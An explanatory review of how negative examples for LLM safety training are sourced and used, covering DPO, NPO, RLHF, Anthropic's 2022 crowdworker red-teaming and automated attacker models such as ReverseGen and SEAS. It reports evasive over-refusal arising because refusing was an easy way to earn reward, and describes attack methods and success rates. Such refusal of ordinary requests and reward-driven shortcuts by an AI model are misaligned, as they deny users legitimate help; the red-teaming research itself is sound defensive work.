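# Where negative examples in safety training should come from

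## What a negative example is and how a model learns from it

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks among the likely ones. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, then on much smaller sets of chosen examples, so that it answers requests usefully and declines the harmful ones. The part of this later training that deals with harmful requests is called safety training. Much of it consists of good answers for the model to imitate, and some consists of bad answers for it to avoid. The bad answers can come from people who attack the model, from other models, from fill-in-the-blank templates, or from occasions when the target model (the one in training) failed by itself.

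A negative example is a prompt together with an answer that developers train the model not to give. Suppose a user asks for a doctor's note saying they had flu on Monday, and adds that they were really at the beach. Writing the note would be the bad answer. The model would do better to decline and offer to help with an honest message to the boss. Some training methods use pairs of answers to the same prompt, and here the forged note would be the rejected answer and the refusal the preferred one.

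### Three authors for one example

The beach example contains three pieces of text (the request, the forged note and the refusal), and each can have a different author. The usual labels for where safety data comes from tend to identify only one of these authors.

"Human red-teaming" is the clearest case, because a person attacking a model to find its failures writes the prompt, but the model generally writes the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's early work, in which crowdworkers probed a model and picked the more harmful of its responses. "Model-written" is vaguer still, since another model may have written the attack, the bad answer, the refusal or all of them. Templates mostly fix the wording of the prompt, or supply one stock refusal for every request. "The model's own failures" means that the model wrote the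 rejected answer, but doesn't specify who wrote the prompt.

The training data in one experiment can come from three different sources, none of them the target model. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took harmful requests from HarmBench, a published benchmark, harmful answers from an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3, and refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The target models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. If such training works, the result alone can't show which of the three sources was responsible.

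### Five ways to train on it

Training methods also differ in which pieces of text they use, and some ignore the rejected answer altogether. Wang and colleagues describe the main methods in a single framework, in which every update moves the model's weights in the direction that makes some answer more likely, multiplied by a number called the gradient coefficient. The update raises the answer's probability if the coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call an update that lowers the probability a negative gradient. They also sort methods by whether they need on-policy samples, which are answers the target model itself generates during training.

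| Method | Pushes up | Pushes down (negative gradient) | Needs on-policy samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | the preferred answer | nothing | no |
| Unlikelihood training | ordinary text, in a separate term | listed bad tokens | only in its sequence-level form |
| Direct preference optimization | the preferred answer | the rejected answer | no |
| Negative preference optimization | nothing | the rejected answer | no |
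| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | samples that score above average | samples that score below average | yes |

In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer ($w$ for "win") and $y_l$ is the rejected one ($l$ for "lose"). The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights answers $x$ with $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that training is meant to reduce.

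Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is plain imitation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

In SFT, the coefficient is $+1$ for every token of the refusal, and the forged note does not appear in the formula. The note's probability may well drop, since the probabilities of all answers sum to one and the refusal now takes a larger share, but SFT does not specifically lower it. It therefore makes no difference in SFT who would have written the rejected answer.

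Unlikelihood training does aim at something. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, devised it against dull repetition rather than harm. When their model always chose its likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their loss at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}^{t} = -\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

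where $C_t$ is the set of tokens to avoid at that position and $y_{<t}$ is the text of the answer so far. If $p$ is the current probability of a bad token, the coefficient on it works out at $-p/(1-p)$. That is $-9$ when the token has a 90% chance of appearing, $-1$ at 50%, and about $-0.01$ at 1%. The push is strong only against tokens the model would really produce.

Welleck and colleagues applied this loss in two ways. The token-level version used fixed human text and penalised words that had already occurred. The sequence-level version penalised repeats in continuations the model wrote. They added the sequence-level version because a model's own text differs from its training text, so a penalty tied to the training set misses some of the mistakes the model actually makes. Fewer than 1,500 sequence-level updates cut repetition substantially.

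Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is an answer's current probability, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, divided by its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the target from before this stage. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model moves from the reference. With $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \rho(y)$, the coefficient is $+\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$ on the preferred answer and the negative of that on the rejected one. Both coefficients shrink in size as $\hat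 r(y_w)$ rises relative to $\hat r(y_l)$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Researchers call the fall of the preferred answer likelihood displacement. DPO can train on any fixed set of answer pairs, regardless of who wrote them. The original recipe samples both answers from the reference model and has people choose between them, but it also allows reusing public datasets. If the model that produced such a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred answers to narrow the mismatch between the two models.

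Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or answers. The texts to remove form the forget set. The crude way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which applies a coefficient of $-1$ to the forget set for as long as training runs. A log-probability can fall forever, so the process has no natural end. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Their remedy keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

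$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho(y_l)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The coefficient is now $-W$, with

$$W = \frac{2\,\rho(y_l)^{\beta}}{1 + \rho(y_l)^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $W$ equals 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely than it was, $W$ falls towards zero, faster for larger $\beta$. Once the answer is a thousand times less likely, $W$ is about 0.002 for $\beta = 1$ but still 0.67 for $\beta = 0.1$. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The NPO loss has no term for a preferred answer, so it doesn't by itself teach the model to refuse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore add an SFT term on refusals.

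Unlike in unlikelihood training, the weights in DPO and NPO depend on how the model's probabilities have changed since training began, regardless of how likely the bad answer was at the start. Suppose the target had a one-in-a-million chance of forging the sick note. Unlikelihood training would barely reduce that chance further, but NPO would start at full weight ($W = 1$) and DPO at half its maximum, just as they would for a failure that happens daily. This matters for the choice of examples because pushing down an already unlikely answer can have side effects. One is the squeezing effect, in which the freed probability moves to the model's most likely answer.

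Reinforcement learning needs no written answers at all. In its simplest form, an algorithm called REINFORCE, the model answers a prompt, a scoring rule or a second model grades the answer, and the weights change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\bar r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the model itself produced $y$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make $y$ likelier. The term $\bar r$ is the normalised grade, which is negative for answers that score below the average. As Tajwar and colleagues point out, this gives reinforcement learning a negative gradient too, although nobody handed it a negative example. Newer algorithms keep the principle. PPO makes several updates from each sample and limits their size,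 while GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and grades each against the group.

The drawback is that a failure has to occur before training can make it less likely. If the model forges the note once in a thousand tries, a batch of 64 answers has about a 6% chance of containing a forgery.

### On-policy, off-policy, and likely anyway

On-policy text comes from the target model at or near its current state. Off-policy text comes from any other source, such as a person, a template, another model, or a much earlier version of the target. Answers sampled from the target just before training are on-policy when training starts, but gradually become off-policy as the weights change.

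Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. Tajwar and colleagues compared many methods on toy problems and full-scale models, and found that methods with on-policy sampling or a negative gradient generally did better than methods with neither. The two helped in separate ways, mostly where the starting model rarely gave the best answers. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *WPO* that being on-policy matters more for rejected answers than for preferred ones. Both results concern general instruction-following, so they are only weak evidence about refusal training.

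Off-policy doesn't have to mean unlikely, though. The standard way to check is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half, and 10,000 to one in ten thousand. Zhou and colleagues use the reciprocal of this quantity, in an adjusted form, to give off-policy pairs more weight in DPO the more they resemble what the target would write.

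On average, models assign higher probability to their own answers than to other models' answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two on 2,000 prompts and found this for every starting model it tested. But other models' answers vary enough in probability that selecting the likeliest ones can improve training. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers to each question from several models, kept those with the highest probability under the target model, and ran ordinary SFT on them. On coding and mathematics, this beat training on the strongest model's answers by up to 13.8 percentage points.

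Harmful text can fit a model's predictions just as well, even when the model didn't write it. In the experiment by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the uncensored model wrote harmful answers to unseen requests. Before any safety training, these answers had a perplexity of 1.84 under Mistral and 1.71 under Llama 3.1, which means both models gave a typical token a probability of more than one half.

A model can assign low perplexity to a harmful answer and still refuse the request. Llama 3.1 assigned slightly higher probability to the harmful answers than Mistral did, yet it complied with only 25% of the plain requests, compared with 67% for Mistral. This may be because perplexity averages over the whole answer, while a refusal is often decided in the first few tokens. In a 200-token answer, an opening token with a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity by only about 3.5%.

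### Measuring what the training did

The perplexity or probability of an answer that training was meant to suppress shows whether the model has become less likely to produce it. Behaviour is measured by how often the model still complies with harmful requests and how often it now refuses harmless ones.

Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer. For judging training data, the useful version relies on requests absent from the training set, since a model could otherwise pass by memorising its refusals. Many attacks take the form of a jailbreak, a prompt built to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common definition as

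$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $q_i$ is one of them, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on attempt $t$, and $K$ is the number of attempts allowed. $J$ is the judge (a person, a list of phrases or another model), which returns 1 for a successful attack. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

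Both $K$ and $J$ can change the result a lot. An attack that works 1% of the time scores about 60% if it gets 90 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% with a judge that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model following a published scoring guide. They read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

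Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared when they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Rates from separate studies of safety training, with different attacks and judges, will often not meet these conditions. Comparing rates before and after training within one study is safer.

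Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts in ten groups of 25. Each safe prompt, such as one asking where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process, uses the vocabulary of an unsafe request. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

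Röttger and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model objects and then helps anyway. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without it, the model fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. An over-refusal rate therefore depends on the system prompt and on whether partial refusals count.

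They trace the problem to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Negative examples could plausibly teach this sensitivity, for instance if every training prompt that contains "kill" is paired with a refusal.

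## Human red-teamers: Anthropic's 2022 attack dialogues

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released a collection of conversations in which people had tried to make its language models misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers hired for small tasks through Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Anthropic trained an assistant on part of these conversations, and early versions of it gave stock replies to almost any sensitive question. The attacks' success rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's, but how the workers' instructions led to the assistant's evasiveness is unusually well documented.

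### How the attacks became a reward

Workers chatted freely with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Before starting, they saw a few example topics and wrote a line about their plan. After each message, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there, usually for one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

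People wrote the prompts, but models wrote both answers. Suppose a worker asked for a forged doctor's note and got one convincing note and one clumsy one. The convincing note would become the rejected answer and the clumsy one the preferred answer, even though neither is a refusal. Showing two answers gave the worker two chances to catch a failure at each turn and produced the pairs needed for training.

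Anthropic used these pairs to train a preference model, a second language model that reads a conversation and gives the latest answer a score $r$. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

A lead of one point, for example, corresponds to a 73% chance that a worker would find answer $A$ less harmful than answer $B$.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a preference model on about 44,000 comparisons from attacks and 96,000 from conversations in which workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer. They then used the model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training prompts included 137,000 from the collected conversations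 and 369,000 that a language model wrote in imitation of human ones.

In this recipe, the workers' choices affect only how the preference model scores the target model's own new answers. The target model never trains directly on the answers the workers rejected.

Nearly all the compared answers came from models with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model). The comparisons were therefore close to on-policy for a target of that size at the start of training, but off-policy for smaller targets. Bai, Jones and colleagues suspect this is why some of the smaller models trained less stably. Models more than fifty times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter ones still improved.

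### Which models and which workers

The workers attacked four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), without knowing which one they faced.

| Model type | Safety measure | Attacks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none; one example conversation sets the format | 5,152 | no clear trend with size |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a well-behaved assistant | 21,957 | about as easy to break as the plain model |
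| Rejection sampling | the preference model keeps the 2 least harmful of 16 answers | 3,981 | hardest to break, often because it was evasive |
| RLHF | reinforcement learning against the preference model | 7,871 | harder to break as size increased |

Nearly half of all attacks (17,739) targeted the largest prompted model, because those conversations supplied the preference model's training data.

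The workers wrote new attacks for each model, so the results suggest that what the preference model had learned carried over to new conversations, at least with attackers from the same pool. The prompted model did surprisingly poorly, since the same kind of prompt had seemed effective in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed questions may have been less adversarial than live attacks.

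Success was hard to judge, though. Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among all four raters was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices between answers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

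About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some were consistently better at it than others, but adjusting for individual skill did not change the main comparison between models. Some workers also took shortcuts, such as asking repeatedly for an insulting term and changing the target group and first letter each time. Mechanical Turk rewarded this by paying per task, so data from human attackers can contain many templated prompts.

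### What the attackers missed

In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Self-harm, child abuse, and terrorism came up less often. Attacks involving non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. According to a summary memo from Anthropic, workers rated misinformation attacks as more successful than attacks about digital piracy.

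The collection had large gaps. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a weakness missing from the collection. Some workers asked how to make bombs or drugs, but it was unclear whether they knew enough to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

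Other prompts were unlikely to elicit harmful answers. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's released comparison data and found questions about alphabet soup and whether time only flows forward. A model can learn little about harm from pairs like these, because neither answer is likely to be harmful.

More recent evidence supports using human attackers, but it doesn't show that they beat every automated method. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report that people succeeded in every scenario where a fixed set of known attacks had failed. Automated attacks that adapted to the defence also did well, with success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences tested.

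*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones. However, only 3–5% of the users automated anything, and they may have been the more skilled ones. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools. The safest reading is that people find failures that a fixed list misses. It is much less clear whether they also find failures that a strong adaptive program would miss.

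### The cost in money and strain

Ganguli and colleagues estimate that they paid crowdworkers at least \$60,000, and that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times higher. Mechanical Turk workers earned \$7.50 to \$9.50 for five conversations, and Upwork workers earned \$20 an hour. Repeating this kind of crowd work for each new model quickly becomes expensive.

The work also exposes people to unpleasant material. Anthropic warned workers in advance, let them choose topics within their own tolerance and encouraged breaks. Ganguli and colleagues report that workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. However, the published figures come from only 49 optional survey responses by 15 people who reviewed finished conversations, which they could preview and skip. Their ratings of "upset" averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

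We can infer little from that about people who invent attacks for months. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the psychological effects have still received little empirical study, and points to the documented harms of similar work such as content moderation. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) identifies having to repeatedly play the part of someone malicious as a strain particular to red-teaming.

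### Why the assistant became evasive

Bai, Jones and colleagues found that many of their earlier RLHF models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. The models might tell a user who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. XSTest did not yet exist, and the paper gives no over-refusal rate for these models, but it offers two explanations for their behavior.

One explanation is that refusing was the easiest way to score well. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and the model only has to learn to recognise harmful requests. The preference model's scores fit this account. The trained assistant scored near the top of the comparison data's range on attack prompts, but within the usual range on ordinary requests. Bai, Jones and colleagues concluded that training had pushed too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough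 on helpfulness.

The other explanation is that the workers' instructions had them always choose the more harmful answer, so each conversation got worse as it went on. After the first turn, the data contained almost no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request. Bai, Jones and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, but their data gave the model no examples of this, only of what to avoid. Later rounds of collection did not fill the gap, since the roughly weekly updates added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no attacks.

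The two goals also conflicted within the preference models. Models trained only on attack comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations. Training on both attack and ordinary comparisons largely fixed this, especially in larger models. Using a larger share of ordinary requests during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem in the assistant itself. Bai, Jones and colleagues also recommended that workers choose the best answer instead of the worst, but in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke the model while choosing its least harmful reply, and made mistakes.

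The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues shows how poor the preferred answers were. They read about 4,200 of them and sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or usefully explained the harm.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

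Poor preferred answers do more damage in DPO, where the usual recipe starts by training the model to imitate them, than in RLHF, where the preference model only needs to learn which answer is better. Chehbouni and colleagues followed the usual DPO recipe with three small, older models and found that over-refusal could differ between demographic groups. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the attack conversations than in the helpful ones, which could encourage the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues describe.

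Most of this evidence suggests that the preferred answers and the rule for choosing them mattered more than the human-written prompts. The 2022 papers can't confirm this, because neither trained a matching model on attacks from a different source. Later work tested human-collected data against generated multi-turn attacks and included human-labelled pairs in comparisons of DPO data.

### Keeping the prompts and replacing the labels

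Anthropic's next method kept the human attacks but dropped the human judgements of harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) combined 42,496 attack prompts written by people with 140,335 written by a model. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered them, often harmfully, then criticised each answer under one of 16 written principles and rewrote it. SFT on the rewrites gave the model examples of good responses, which the attack dialogues had rarely provided.

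In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each attack prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a new preference model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then applied reinforcement learning as before. They describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers judged it more harmless than the assistants trained on human harm labels.

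All the reinforcement learning runs, including a new run with the human labels, used the same training prompts, so differences in prompts can't explain why the human-labelled assistant was evasive and the new assistant was not. Several other things differed, including the answer pairs, the labels and the starting model for reinforcement learning.

The comparison also favoured the new method somewhat. Its judges had instructions to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but the workers behind the older data did not. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this, and think the older instructions probably produced a lot of data that favoured evasiveness. Too much training with their method also made the assistant harsh or led it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

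### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI later changed the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

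Safe-completion training scores the answer with

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a serious violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. A forged doctor's note would earn nothing if $s = 0$, however convincing it was. A bare refusal would be safe but earn little, because $h$ would be low. Declining and offering to help with an honest message to the boss could score well on both.

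Yuan and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, but different approaches to safety training. They sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each model answer each one four times, and used a reasoning model to grade the answers. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although its unsafe answers were generally less severe.

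The new reward discouraged bare refusals and the grading scale gave them the lowest mark, so a large gain in helpfulness was likely. A separate test with human reviewers is therefore more convincing. Three to five people compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%, with the rest tied.

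On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, whose thinking version was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison between the two versions is better evidence for the training method. Both tests drew on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which tests a model less severely than the persistent attackers Anthropic hired in 2022 did.

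## Attack prompts written by another model

A language model can write attack prompts much faster and more cheaply than crowdworkers can. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried this on a DeepMind chatbot based on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. An attacker model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. In the simplest version, the attacker was Gopher itself, continuing a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million such questions, 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply.

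Perez and colleagues compared the generated questions with 2,598 opening questions that paid adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. About 36% of the human questions were offensive themselves, against 2.3% of the simplest generated ones, so the generated questions exposed failures that an ordinary user might run into. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 never occurred in the human dataset. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automatic attacks complement each other. The method still relied on human work, since the offensiveness classifier was trained on the same human dataset.

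They suggested three ways to use the failures, though only later projects did any retraining. Developers could delete the source text (one offensive joke occurred 546 times in the training corpus), apply unlikelihood training to the bad replies, or train the attacker and the target chatbot together.

### ReverseGen: a changing attacker and a frozen target

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, trained a small model to find another model's weak points. Their method, ReverseGen, has four steps:

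1. The attacker learns by SFT to write harmful requests in the style of 6,277 examples from Anthropic's human attack dialogues.
2. It writes new requests, the target answers them, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the answers.
3. DPO makes the attacker likelier to write requests that caused a failure and less likely to write requests that didn't.
4. After three rounds of steps 2 and 3, the target trains once on the requests that the attacker has found.

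A Llama 2 attacker succeeded against Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, 5.4% of the time after step 1 and 87.8% of the time after three rounds. The same kind of attacker succeeded only 8.5% of the time against Llama 2's chat version.

The target's harmful answers serve only to select requests. Step 4 is SFT on safe answers that the target itself writes when given an added instruction to respond safely. The table gives attack success rates against Vicuna before and after this training, with Llama 2 as the attacker. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are public lists of harmful requests.

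| Training requests | Held-out Anthropic requests | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.36% | 3.46% | 24% |
| From the attacker after step 1 only | 2.07% | 0.77% | 6% |
| From the attacker after three rounds | 1.60% | 0.38% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from requests written by an attacker that had never been rewarded for causing failures. The three rounds added little in absolute terms, since the last two rows differ by about two of AdvBench's 520 requests. With a smaller attacker, the extra rounds made the result on the held-out Anthropic requests slightly worse (2.16% instead of 1.41%).

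Li and colleagues did not test over-refusal, which is a serious gap for a method that trains the target on safe answers to harmful requests. They report that their data beat human-written data, but that comparison measured honesty, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With 2,448 questions from each source, the calibration scores were almost equal (0.703 for ReverseGen and 0.701 for the human data). ReverseGen's score rose to 0.763 only when it supplied 10,000 questions, so its advantage came from quantity.

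### SEAS: retraining both models

In ReverseGen, the attacker is never run against a target that has been trained on its attacks. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead updated both models in every round. Both started from Llama 3 8B. The attacker was first trained on about 16,000 harmful prompts from crowdworkers, manual rewriting and public datasets. The target was trained to follow instructions on about 101,000 ordinary examples, with no extra safety training.

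Each round began with 5,000 sets of example prompts. The attacker wrote five new prompts for each set, and the target answered each one five times, giving 125,000 answers, which Llama Guard 2 labelled. Diao and colleagues then used DPO to train the attacker on about 4,800 pairs of successful and failed attacks, and the target on 2,000 pairs of its own safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. Both answers in the target's pairs were therefore on-policy at the start of each update. They also mixed in 7,000 to 14,000 ordinary preference pairs per round to preserve general ability.

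On the project's own test prompts, attack success fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, 11.0% and 7.0% over the three rounds. On a test set from Anthropic's dialogues it fell from 20.4% to 2.5%, mostly in the first round. The results look much less reassuring when the newest attacker does the testing:

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
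| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

After three rounds, the target resisted the original attacker almost completely but gave harmful answers to 74% of the newest attacker's prompts. Training had made it safer against the attacks it had seen and many similar ones, but the attacker kept finding new attacks, which a low score on a fixed test can't reveal.

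After one round, attack success on the project's test was 67.9% with SFT and 21.4% with DPO on the same data. SFT doesn't use the unsafe answers, which suggests that much of DPO's gain came from making the target's own bad answers less likely. Diao and colleagues also trained the original target on the data from all three rounds at once. This lowered attack success only to 26.8%, compared with 7.0% when they trained in stages. One plausible reason is that answers from later versions of the target are off-policy for the original one.

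Over-refusal did not get noticeably worse. The model kept refusing XSTest's safe prompts at roughly the same rate, and from round to round it refused fewer of the 300 harmless prompts that experts had written in the style of attacks. The large share of ordinary data may have helped.

The final target was still slightly easier to attack than Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, which had undergone extensive human red-teaming. On the project's test, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against the final target and 5.5% against Meta's model. Meta's model also refused many of the 300 harmless prompts, and the two models differ in far more than who wrote the attacks, so the comparison provides little evidence about human-written prompts.

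### Attackers that repeat themselves

Rewarding an attacker model for each success gives it no incentive to find a second method once one works. Perez and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. It drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Thousands of prompts this similar are little more useful for safety training than a single one.

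Their remedy was a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's starting point:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the attacker succeeds more often, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ grows as its word choices diverge from the starting model's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The "invisible" questions came from $\alpha = 0.3$. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the attacker succeeded less often, but its questions were about as varied and as effective as the human ones.

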